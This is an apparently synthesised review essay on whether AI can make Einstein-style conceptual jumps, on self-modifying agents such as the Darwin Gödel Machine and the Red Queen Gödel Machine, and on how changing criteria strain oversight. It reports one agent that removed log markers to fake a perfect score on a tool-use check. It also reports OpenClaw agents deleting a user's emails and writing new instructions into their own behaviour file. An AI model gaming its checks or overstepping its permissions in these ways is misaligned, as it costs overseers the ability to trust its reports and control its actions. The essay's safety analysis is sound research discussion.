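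SEAL did not solve forgetting, since the model's answers about earlier passages got worse as it absorbed later ones. The reward also required questions from outside. The model learned facts from a text, but none of these experiments tested whether a model can invent a primitive, store it and build further primitives on it, which closing the vocabulary gap would require.

Cao and Yang suspect that the training data is part of the problem. Textbooks use "entropy" and "eigenvalue" as finished ideas and rarely record what people could not express before these concepts existed. Cao and Yang suggest training on examples that show how the old concepts failed, the new definition, and the later problems it made easy.

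### The argument that language models can't jump

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that better data of this kind wouldn't be enough. He focuses on the starting assumptions of scientific theories, using general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as his case study.

The argument uses a distinction from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction applies a rule: rain wets the street and it rained, so the street is wet. Induction finds a rule: the street was wet after every rainfall, so rain wets it. Abduction proposes an explanation: the street is wet, and rain would explain that, so perhaps it rained. The explanation may also be a rule that nobody has thought of before. Zahavy's premises are roughly these:

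1. Einstein could not have reached general relativity by induction, because almost no data contradicted Newton.
2. He could not have reached it by deduction, because deduction needs assumptions to start from.
3. He reached it by abduction, and did so by imagining physical sensations.
4. Language models work with words and have no access to the sensations behind them.

Therefore, they can't make the jump to new assumptions.

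The premise about induction has good historical support. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on. Only Mercury's orbit differed slightly from predictions, and astronomers attributed the difference to an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan. A system trained to reduce prediction errors would have had almost no errors left to reduce.

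A theory can conflict with another theory as well as with data. Newton's gravity, for example, acts instantly at any distance, which conflicts with special relativity. Zahavy accepts that an AI system could detect such a conflict, much as it detects a bug in code, but thinks repairing it is a separate and harder task. He also objects to the idea that Einstein was compressing theories instead of data, because the work became far more complicated before it became simple, and a system that favoured short descriptions would have added Vulcan instead. This objection holds for a system that always takes the best next step, but less clearly for one that keeps an archive of unpromising ideas, since novelty search solved its maze by first moving away from the goal.

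Zahavy accepts that a current model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly deduce the equations, and might avoid the mistake that delayed Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann by two years. One critic, Zheng-Xin, points out that Richard Feynman later derived the same equations from special relativity and quantum field theory. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) discusses this reply, which shows that a starting assumption in one theory can be a conclusion in another. However, quantum field theory did not exist in 1915, so neither Einstein nor a model with only the knowledge of his time could have used Feynman's derivation.

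The premise about sensation is the weakest. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. Anything the physicist drops hits the floor exactly as it would under gravity, so Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally the same. Even if he needed to imagine how this would feel, other people might reach the same conclusion without doing so. Another critic, Farmer, suggests that some discoveries consist of recognizing that two separately developed structures are the same, which a diagram can reveal without any physical experience. Einstein's insight may be one of these discoveries.

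Balani and Panda offer Max Planck as a counterexample. In 1900 Planck assumed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed units, $E = h\nu$, where $\nu$ is the frequency and $h$ a new constant. He needed mathematics to do this, but no imagined sensations. Balani and Panda go too far, however, when they say that he had no data to compress. New measurements of heat radiation had just contradicted the accepted formula, and Planck found one that fitted them before he looked for a reason behind it. His case therefore counts against the need for a body, but he relied partly on induction.

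Their own theory is that a model faces no penalty for being wrong. Planck could not accept a theory that predicted infinite energy, whereas a model with fixed weights loses nothing when it repeats an error. They cite results in which a model's accuracy fell from 100% to 17% as questions about causes got harder, while its uncertainty about its output hardly changed. This is good evidence of misplaced confidence, but it doesn't show that a model can't give up a rule. The theory also covers only models with fixed weights, since mistakes do change a model during training with rewards.

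Zahavy limits the claim about sensation. He writes that in mathematics the simulation would take place in "the abstract landscape of formal systems", which a language model can already explore with a proof checker or a Python interpreter. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) extends Zahavy's question to mathematics and describes four routes to new content, but leaves open whether each is a form of abduction. For physics, Zahavy recommends world models, which generate a simulated environment and let an agent act in it. An agent could, for example, cut the elevator's cable and observe the result.

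### Testing for the jump

Some researchers have tried to measure parts of the jump directly. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) sets problems with a familiar default answer that the stated constraints rule out. Several models dropped the default and found the one structure that satisfied the constraints. So models can abandon a standard answer when told what is wrong with it, but the experiment doesn't test whether they can come up with the constraints themselves, as Einstein had to.

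*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) notes that Zahavy's limit is still disputed, because laboratories have confirmed selected predictions from Co-Scientist, a Google system that generates hypotheses. However, a correct hypothesis is not necessarily a new starting assumption, and most can be stated in terms the field already uses. Models are also trained on many explanations, so they may produce what looks like abduction by imitating those explanations.

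*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small test that separates memory from judgment. A 20-billion-parameter model had to say which of two theories reinterpreted the evidence, as Einstein's did, and which only patched the old view. Three of the five cases came from history, and the researchers invented the other two. In a second version of the test, they replaced every identifying name.

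| Case | Real names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein against Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals against ordinary twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Dark energy against gray dust | 67% | 42% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model seems to have relied mostly on recognizing famous episodes. The exception was Einstein's case, which it got right every time, perhaps because it recognized the equations without the names. The test covered only one fairly small model and five cases, so it is weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

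A more ambitious test is to train a model only on text from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, suggested a cutoff of 1911, with general relativity as the target. Asking a modern model to forget everything after 1911 is no substitute because, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), such prompts don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when it is only indirectly related to the question.

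*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a newspaper article based on a report in Nature, describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla told the model about observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and gave it Einstein's elevator thought experiment. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it did not develop the suggestion. Most of its answers failed, and it largely imitated the language of old physics books.

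The largest such model in early 2026 was talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) proposes testing it on later inventions such as the helicopter and the Turing machine, but reports no results from such tests. It does report a test of whether talkie could learn Python, which was released in 1991, from a few examples in its context window. Given 100 attempts per problem, the model solved some, all with one-line programs or small edits to the examples. In the best case, it was given a function that shifts each letter forward by five places and wrote the reverse function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

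Later knowledge also leaks in through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. Talkie could name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed in the 1930s and give some information about the United Nations. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures leakage with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025, checking how probable a model rates text about each event and whether it can recall the event. Any apparent rediscovery would need a check like this.

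Failure is just as hard to interpret. Talkie had about a fortieth as much text as the small modern model SmolLM3, and much of it was full of scanning errors. In a controlled comparison, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on raw scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on clean transcriptions of the same texts. A model that can barely write one line of Python would probably not find general relativity even if other language models could. Hints are a further problem, because Hla supplied the elevator, and on Zahavy's account imagining the elevator was the jump.

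An easier method is to compare a modern model's work on papers from before and after its training cutoff. *InquiTree* (2026) did this with tasks based on published research, and every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on the later papers. This is consistent with models relying partly on memory, though the later papers may also have been harder.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends testing AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws. Nobody has written about these laws, so the answers can't leak into the training data. If AI systems could find simple laws there but found none in the real world, the remaining laws of physics might be too complex or too hard to test.

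Keyon Vafa, Mullainathan and colleagues had already run a similar experiment in 2025, with a model trained on simulated planets that obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned to predict the orbits, but when the researchers worked out which force law its predictions implied, they got a different wrong law for each planetary system. Training had rewarded the model only for accurate predictions, and a separate rule of thumb for each system was accurate enough. Mullainathan suggests judging theories by their simplicity and range as well as their accuracy. Amortized compression would favor both qualities, since one law that covers every system takes fewer bits than a new law for each.

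## Agents that rewrite their own code and evaluators

In most AI systems, only people can change the evaluator, for example to judge theories by simplicity as well as accuracy. Since 2025, researchers have built agents that edit their own code, and one system from 2026 also replaces the evaluators that score its agents.

### Evolving programs under a fixed evaluator

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, uses a language model to rewrite one function in a program. People write the rest of the program, and an evaluator runs it and scores the result. One of the test problems resembles the card game Set. Each card has four features, such as color, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a set if, for every feature, their values are all the same or all different. With four features, a player can lay out at most 20 cards without forming a set. For a version with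 eight features, FunSearch wrote a program that built a collection of 512 cards containing no set, beating the previous record of 496.

Such searches can be slow. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that FunSearch needed about a million iterations to make another of its discoveries, a rule for packing items into bins.

AlphaEvolve can edit much longer programs. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. It also sped up part of the software that trains Gemini, the language model it runs on, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1%. AlphaEvolve therefore contributed slightly to its own successor, but engineers chose the task and decided how to score the results. EvoX, a 2026 system that Cao and Yang place one level higher, also evolves parts of its search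 strategy.

### Rewriting only after a proof

In 2003 Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that could rewrite any part of itself. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. The program contains a formal description of its own code and a utility function, which is a formula for how well it is doing. While one part of the program works on its tasks, another searches for a proof that making a particular change now gives a higher expected utility than continuing to search for a better one. The program makes a change only after it finds such a proof.

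The program must compare each change with further searching because, if it accepted any improvement, it might take a small one that ruled out a larger one later. The same condition applies to changes in the proof search and even in the utility function. A program whose utility depends on sorting lists quickly could switch to another utility function only if it proved that the switch would make it sort faster. In practice, a program would nearly always keep its original utility function.

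The design is also impractical for today's agents because it requires a proof. Whether a change helps a coding agent depends on what its language model will write and what tasks its users will give it, and nobody knows how to prove useful theorems about either.

### Replacing proof with tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, tests changes instead of proving that they help. It starts with a single coding agent, made of a language model and the ordinary code around it, and repeats three steps:

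1. The software picks an agent from an archive. It favors agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent examines a record of tasks it failed and edits a copy of its own code.
3. The edited agent attempts a set of coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it enters the archive with its score.

The agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The language model's weights never changed, so the gains came from other changes, such as better tools for viewing and editing files.

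In a further experiment, an agent interfered with its own evaluation. The researchers wanted to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they had never run, and their check relied on markers in the agent's log. The agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which left the check with nothing to detect.

The Huxley Gödel Machine, also from 2025, picks parents differently, because an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. It pools the results of each agent $a$ and all its descendants into a measure called clade metaproductivity:

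$$\text{CMP}(a) = \frac{S_a^C}{S_a^C + F_a^C}$$

Here $S_a^C$ and $F_a^C$ are the successes and failures of the whole family. Suppose every agent takes ten tests. Agent A passes six, but its two children pass three each. Agent B passes five, and its two children pass seven and six. Agent A has the better score, but its family passed 40% of its tests and agent B's family passed 60%, so the search is more likely to build on agent B. Using a small model, GPT-5-mini, this method developed an agent that matched the best human-designed agents on a version of SWE-bench when the agent ran with GPT-5.

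Both systems benefit because editing an agent is itself a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming may also get better at editing itself. An agent that reviews papers doesn't have this advantage. HyperAgents (Zhang et al., 2026) addresses this by putting a task agent, which does the work, and a meta-agent in one editable program. The meta-agent edits the whole program, including its own code. This made self-improvement possible in tasks such as reviewing papers and writing reward functions for simulated robots.

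| System | What it can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | One function | The rest of the program, the search and the evaluator |
| AlphaEvolve | The user's program | The search and the evaluator |
| Gödel machine | All its own code | In practice, the original utility function |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The language model, the tests and the rule for picking parents |
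| Huxley Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The same, with a different rule for picking parents |
| HyperAgents | The agent's code and the code that edits it | The language model, the tests and the outer search |

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

A fixed test stops being useful once agents pass nearly all of it or learn to cheat on it. Some tasks have no test at all. For example, researchers have collections of human verdicts on scientific papers, but no program can score a new paper with certainty.

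*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents. "Red Queen" refers to the biologist Leigh Van Valen's hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do, just as the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass* has to run to stay in place.

Each entry in the archive is a workspace. It might contain a paper writer, a paper reviewer and a meta-agent that can edit the code of all three. The search runs in periods called epochs:

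1. Throughout an epoch, one frozen reviewer scores every writer's papers.
2. Meanwhile, the search develops new reviewers, called challengers. It tests them on an anchor, which is a fixed collection of examples with known verdicts.
3. At the end of the epoch, the best challenger replaces the current reviewer if it did better on the anchor. The current reviewer wins ties.
4. The software erases every score that depended on the old reviewer, and a new epoch begins.

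The anchor for agents that review papers is real decisions to accept or reject papers, and for agents that grade proofs it is the grades people gave to International Mathematical Olympiad solutions. Agents that review code have to predict whether past software changes were accepted or rejected.

A challenger that has attempted only a few examples might look good by luck. The system therefore compares cautious estimates of each evaluator's success rate:

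$$BB_\epsilon(a) = \text{Quantile}_\epsilon\big[\text{Beta}(1+S_a,\ 1+F_a)\big]$$

$S_a$ and $F_a$ are the evaluator's successes and failures, and the Beta distribution describes how plausible each success rate is. With $\epsilon$ set to 0.05, the true rate has a 95% chance of being above the estimate, under the model's assumptions. A challenger that judged 9 of 10 examples correctly gets an estimate of about 0.64, so it doesn't replace a reviewer that judged 80 of 100 correctly, whose estimate is about 0.73.

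Iacob and colleagues also limit how far a mistaken replacement can lower the evaluator's true score on the anchor. If every estimate is within $\eta$ of the true score, and the evaluator with the highest estimate wins, the new evaluator's true score can be at most $2\eta$ lower than the old one's. For example, if estimates are accurate to three percentage points, one replacement can lower the true score by at most six points.

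The system erases only the results that depend on the evaluator being replaced. Suppose a coding agent has passed 30 of 40 software tests, and the current code reviewer has approved 25 of its 40 changes. When a new reviewer takes over, the system keeps the test results but deletes the approvals, because the new reviewer might have rejected some of those changes. The new reviewer then judges old work only when the search returns to it.

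The epochs get longer to limit the number of repeated evaluations. If they end after 100, 200, 400 and 800 evaluations, repeating every earlier evaluation at the end of each epoch takes at most 1,500 extra evaluations, compared with about 320,000 if this were done after every single evaluation. With erasure, the ranking of agents changed considerably when a new evaluator arrived and never returned to the old order, although the best family of agents survived. The ranking hardly changed without erasure.

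Finally, the system can use an evaluator's past decisions to test its successors. Iacob and colleagues found that a reviewer from an ordinary search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. The Red Queen system therefore puts the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer accepted into an adversarial pool. Later reviewers earn credit for rejecting those papers as well as for matching the human decisions.

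The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the papers in the human collection and 29–31% of those by the system's own writers. It still agreed with 80% of the human decisions, though the more lenient reviewer agreed with more. The similar acceptance rates don't prove that the reviewer is fair, because nobody established that the two groups of papers were about equally good. Every AI-written paper in the pool also counts as deserving rejection, whatever its quality.

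### What changing the evaluators achieved

Iacob and colleagues compared their system with a baseline that combines the editable programs of HyperAgents with the Huxley search and never changes its evaluators. The clearest result comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks. Both searches used GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, so the model did relatively little thinking before acting. The table gives the percentage of unseen tasks that each coder solved, including at higher effort.

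| | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in a simple harness | 68.8 | 76.8 | 83.0 |
| Best coder from the baseline search | 75.0 | 78.6 | 82.1 |
| Best coder from the Red Queen search | 82.1 | 85.7 | 85.7 |

Both searches also used the benchmark's own tests as a guide, so the evolving code reviewer must have added something useful. The two systems were about equally good after the same amount of searching, but then the baseline stopped improving while the Red Queen system kept improving. Iacob and colleagues point out that 83% of the accepted edits changed code that the coder and the reviewer share, so work on one agent may often have helped the other. On Polyglot the gain was much smaller (71.7% against 69.9%), but the search needed fewer tokens.

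They also tried changing the tasks instead of the evaluator. Agents wrote reward functions for a four-legged robot learning to walk, and the system put larger and larger obstacles in the robot's path. The researchers then tested the agents on a different task, teaching the robot to jump. All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of the five without.

Paper writing is harder to assess because it has no objective test. Four AI reviewers decided whether to accept each writer's papers.

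| Reviewer | Baseline writer | Red Queen writer, similar search cost | Red Queen writer, full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reviewer from Sakana AI | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| HyperAgents reviewer | 12% | 43% | 40% |
| Baseline reviewer | 64% | 81% | 86% |
| Red Queen reviewer | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 38.8% | 40.5% |

The improvement doesn't depend on the system's own reviewer. Without it, the averages would be about 26%, 42% and 44%. But the full search used about five times as many tokens as the smaller one for very little extra improvement. The reviewers also disagree widely, with one accepting 5% of the best writer's papers and another 86%. No human reviewer read any of them. The experiment shows that the new writers are better at satisfying several AI reviewers, which could mean better science or a more persuasive style.

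Three AI graders marked each Olympiad proof from 0 to 7. One competitor was a fixed system that people had designed for such problems, and it had performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad.

| Prover | Average mark | At least 6 out of 7 | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed system designed by people | 4.07 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Baseline search | 3.73 | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| Red Queen search | 4.33 | 61.7% | 48.3% |

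The Red Queen prover had the highest average because it wrote more proofs that were nearly complete, but it wrote fewer perfect ones than the fixed system. A mathematician might reasonably prefer the fixed system, since a proof with a gap doesn't establish its result. The standard errors are about 0.4 marks and 6.5 percentage points, so chance could account for all these differences. When Iacob and colleagues left out their own grader, the Red Queen prover and the fixed system had almost the same average, at 4.03 and 4.08.

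Changing evaluators helped most clearly where objective tests could confirm the result. The evidence is weakest for tasks such as writing papers, where a system would most need its own evaluator.

### Whether the system owns its evaluator

A system has its own evaluator, in the sense used for the picture-breeding program, if the standard belongs to the system and the system's discoveries can change that standard. The Red Queen system partly meets this test. It writes its reviewers' code, replaces reviewers without a person's approval, and uses papers it produced to make later reviewers stricter. In Kahl's terms, the system can operate on its own evaluative function.

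But the system judges reviewers by a standard that it can't change. People supplied the labeled examples, set the rule for replacing a reviewer and decided to reward the rejection of AI-written papers. This standard is a second evaluator, outside the system, that judges the one inside. Kahl's test leads to a regress of such evaluators, and the researchers stop it after one step.

The outside anchor, like Absolute Zero's fixed reward, prevents the system from making its own test easier. If a lenient reviewer could choose its own anchor, it might choose one that rewards leniency, much as one of Eurisko's heuristics took credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

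The anchor also limits which ideas the system can learn to rate highly. A reviewer trained to predict decisions about existing papers may learn to reject a strange but important idea for the same reasons people would have rejected it. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that such labels may impose a ceiling, and they propose the adversarial pool as a way past it. The pool did push the reviewer away from matching human decisions, but only by making it stricter. It gave the reviewer no way to recognize a valuable concept that human reviewers had missed, which is the harder part of the verifier gap.

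Cao and Yang call the Red Queen system a partial exception to their claim that current systems don't control their own verifiers. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude that, across the field, systems can retain useful changes and sometimes get better at making further ones, but no study has established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

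### Why changing criteria make oversight harder

The fixed criterion that keeps the system from being fully open-ended also makes it easier to oversee. People usually approve a system by testing it and assuming that it will keep behaving in roughly the same way. A fixed criterion can support that assumption even when individual actions are unpredictable. For example, someone who can't guess a strong chess program's next move can still predict that it will probably win, because it always selects moves for winning. If it could start selecting moves for beauty instead, its results would be unpredictable too.

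An open-ended system has to keep surprising its observers, and many researchers think it must also be able to revise its criteria. Passing a test under one set of criteria may therefore be weak evidence of what the system will do under the next.

Sheth and colleagues express this as a problem of approvals that expire. Let $h(A_{t'}) \ge 0$ be the harm that a future artifact would do, and $M_t$ what an observer has learned by time $t$. The estimated risk is

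$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t\big]$$

An artifact is acceptable if this value is at most some threshold $\epsilon$. The approval fails if one artifact is within the threshold and a later one exceeds it. For example, an overseer might correctly approve a system's first hundred molecules and wrongly assume that the approval covers the next hundred.

The formula uses the observer's knowledge at time $t$ for both artifacts, so it describes a danger that the observer could already have estimated and leaves out the worst case. An overseer may also badly underestimate the risk of a molecule unlike any that came before. Novelty doesn't imply harm, since a program that endlessly invents new wallpaper patterns could be very hard to predict but harmless. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone don't imply a loss of alignment with human values. Their argument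 is most convincing for systems that can act on the world or make something dangerous.

Two reported incidents involve OpenClaw, a popular agent that runs on people's own computers. In one, the agent had been told to ask before acting, but its software dropped that instruction while shortening a long context, and the agent began deleting its user's emails. In the other, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file describing how it should behave. The user noticed two weeks later. The first incident was a memory failure in which the agent adopted no new criterion. The second is closer to an agent changing its own criteria, because it changed the text that guided its later behavior.

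### Three levels of incentives

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) explain how a system's aims can drift even if nobody changes its top criterion. They distinguish the ideal objective (what the designers want) from the explicit incentives that drive the search and the agent incentives that the resulting agents develop.

In the paper-writing experiment, the ideal objective is good science and the explicit incentive is acceptance by the current reviewer. The writers may develop habits such as claiming slightly more than the data support, if those habits helped earlier writers get accepted. In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive is usually a direct translation of what the designers want. In open-ended search, it is often a guess about what conditions will lead to interesting results, so it is a less reliable way to control the outcome.

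Evolution is the main example. Its explicit incentive is survival and reproduction, but people developed desires that only tended to promote them, and birth control now lets people satisfy those desires without reproducing. Ecoffet and colleagues think this was mostly fortunate, arguing that justice and art would not have lasted if people had single-mindedly maximized their number of descendants. But a designer who wanted reproduction would see the same history as a complete loss of control.

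Designers may be able to build open-ended systems under a criterion that never changes, since evolution kept one criterion for billions of years and remained open-ended. But this would not guarantee safety, because people evolved under that criterion and still developed other aims. A fixed criterion controls which agents survive the search but does not determine what they will do in conditions the search never tested.

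Ecoffet and colleagues leave open whether designers can control an open-ended search. Small changes at the start might have large, unpredictable effects later, but the search may also have regularities that designers could use. They compare two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including discoveries that make weapons easier to build. In the other, a central agency decides what everyone works on and what they may share, and progress slows. Nobody knows which arrangement between these extremes gives the most benefit for the least risk.

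Hughes and colleagues also point out that a designer who dislikes an ordinary agent's behavior can change its objective, but an open-ended system often has no well-defined objective to change. Steering such a system toward a goal while keeping it open-ended is an unsolved problem. Steering also affects how useful the system is, because one free to explore all of mathematics might spend its time on obscure theorems.

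Cao and Yang want AI to reach the top level of their ladder, but they give a similar warning about their own proposal. A system that revises its evaluators could drift from its original objectives, exploit the rough measures that guide it, or create harmful concepts. They conclude that the ability that would make the system open-ended would also make it hard to constrain, and that designers should limit self-modification from the start.

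### Anchors, limits and work that people can follow

One reply is to let the working criteria change while a higher standard stays fixed, as in the Red Queen system. Several of its features would help with oversight. Each evaluator stays frozen for a whole epoch, which gives people time to inspect it. The meta-agent can see its agents' results on one set of examples, while the software uses a second set to select evaluators and reserves a third for the final test.

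Selective erasure could also apply to safety tests. Developers could record which components each test depended on and cancel its result when one of them changes. This would prevent outdated approvals from remaining in force, but it could require repeating many tests, since most edits in the coding experiments changed code that several agents shared.

However, an anchor protects only the qualities it measures. Paper acceptance decisions contain little information about whether a result is dangerous, so a reviewer could match them perfectly and still approve instructions for making a pathogen. A safety anchor would need its own examples, and people would have to add new ones as the system moved into new subjects.

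Designers can also limit what the system may change or explore. Sheth and colleagues suggest rules that the system must never break, budgets for how much more complex each new artifact may be, and searches that stay close to behavior known to be safe. The last two can conflict with open-endedness. A limit on each step still lets many small changes add up to a large one. A limit on the total distance from a safe starting point prevents this drift, but the system may eventually run out of new things to produce. NOVA's anchored retraining has the same weakness, since results that were very improbable at the start remain so.

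Another proposal is to let oversight evolve too, with an AI overseer that could learn to recognize new kinds of artifacts as they appear. This might help people keep up, but someone would have to check that the overseer's standards hadn't drifted. Sheth and colleagues also discuss the more optimistic view that groups of agents may develop cooperative behavior by themselves. They reply that coordination in a controlled experiment doesn't show that agents will regulate themselves reliably over long periods, and coordination can also spread a failure.

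Hughes and colleagues base their reply on their definition of open-endedness. Under that definition, a system stops being open-ended for people once they can't learn from its artifacts, so helping people understand the artifacts serves both open-endedness and oversight. The system could explain its results, or its designers could make teaching people part of its task. The system should also draw people's attention to important surprises.

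This removes only part of the conflict. The learnability condition requires only that each new artifact make later ones easier to predict. The predictions may still be poor, and the novelty condition guarantees that some artifacts far in the future will be harder to predict from what people know now. People may understand an artifact only after they have seen it, which is soon enough for a theorem but may be too late for an irreversible action, such as releasing an organism.

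For this reason, the acceptable amount of freedom depends on the use. Sheth and colleagues would allow more of it in art and games than in drug discovery. They also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must worsen the third. They don't prove this, and better tools for understanding AI systems might improve safety without reducing speed. But if the tools don't improve, a system that produces new kinds of artifacts faster than people can examine them will leave more of them unexamined.

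### What AI companies plan

The companies building the strongest models are already using them to develop their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. The company writes that it hasn't reached that point and that reaching it isn't inevitable, but could happen sooner than most institutions are ready for. It also warns that this might increase the risk of people losing control. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, June 2026) reported that the company wanted AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin to build their successors.

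By September, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development on models, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Anthropic counts a task as led by Claude if Claude can do most of it from a general instruction, with people still supervising. In the same month, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. It added that rapid self-improvement isn't necessarily something to pursue, and that the decision to pursue it must depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices. Elon Musk sounded more eager in March, when he said people were gradually becoming less involved in improving xAI's Grok models.

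Outside experts disagree about how new this is. John Thickstun of Cornell University told ABC News that, for years, developers have used each generation of models to write code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, thinks the companies are now much closer to large, autonomous improvements, and said the project is probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

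An AI system can lead a large share of research without controlling the criteria used to judge it. A model could do nearly all the work on its successor while people write the tests that the successor must pass, much as AlphaEvolve's users write its evaluation functions. Writing those tests could give a model more influence, even if it did a much smaller share of the work.
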